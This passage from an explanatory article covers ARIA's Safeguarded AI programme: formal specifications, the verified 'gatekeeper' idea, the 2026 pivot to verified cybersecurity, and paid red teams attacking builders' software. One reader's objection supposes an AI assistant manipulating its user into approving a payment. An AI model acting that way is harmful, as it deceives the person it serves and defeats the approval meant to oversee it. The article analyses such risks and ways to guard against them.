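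Third, she argues that specifications can improve over time, as AI critics find flaws and engineers revise the text under version control, the way programmers revise code. She gives no measurements, but the argument is more plausible now that changing one rule no longer means months of manual proof work.

One reader, who had attended the workshop where the proposal took shape, objects that advocates talk about closed, well-understood settings when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but about powerful AI systems in the near future when they argue that guarantees are important. Another reader asks how anyone would specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology. Narrow rules don't solve this problem, because a program can stop an assistant from making a payment without its user's approval but can't detect whether the assistant manipulated the user into approving.

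### What ARIA chose to fund

ARIA's decisions since late 2025 show what the directors of one ambitious programme considered practical. The original Safeguarded AI thesis expressed the hope of building a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". By May 2026, the second version of the thesis described timely international agreement on this as less likely and put more weight on making society resilient, with cybersecurity as the first focus.

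Dalrymple gives the reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). AI was advancing faster than he had expected, so the programme had to make a difference sooner. Information technology offers much quicker feedback than physical systems. Critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems also increasingly runs over the internet, and AI lets more people attack it. He proposed a formally verified firewall as the first demonstration. An American military research programme had set a precedent a decade earlier by showing that formally verified software could make real vehicles much harder to hack.

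ARIA's £20 million call for proposals, from May 2026, defines "pure cyber" attacks as those that work only by sending bits through wires. Unlike a general assistant, a system facing only these attacks has a bounded attack surface, which engineers can in principle describe completely, because attackers can reach the system only through its inputs.

The directors plan to move on to richer systems as the tools improve, and their list of possible applications includes medical devices and robots that work around people. They didn't say that specifications for more open-ended systems are impossible. Urgency seems to have mattered at least as much as feasibility in their choice of where to start.

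Even for cybersecurity, ARIA doesn't rely on proofs alone. It warns in its call that a specification may be incomplete, that the threat model may omit real attacks, and that assumptions may fail in use. ARIA therefore planned to fund three to six teams to build verified software and a separate team to break it, with £2 million to £3 million for the attackers, nearly as much as for each team of builders. In every eight-week cycle, the builders have six weeks to write and verify a component, the attackers have one week to attack it, and the builders spend the last week studying the results and choosing a new target.

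Limiting the specification to pure cyber attacks makes the task manageable but leaves out most of the damage. ARIA cites estimates that these attacks account for 30% to 40% of the cost of all cyberattacks. The other attacks depend on phishing, other deception, or compromised suppliers, and a specification covering them would again have to describe what people might do.
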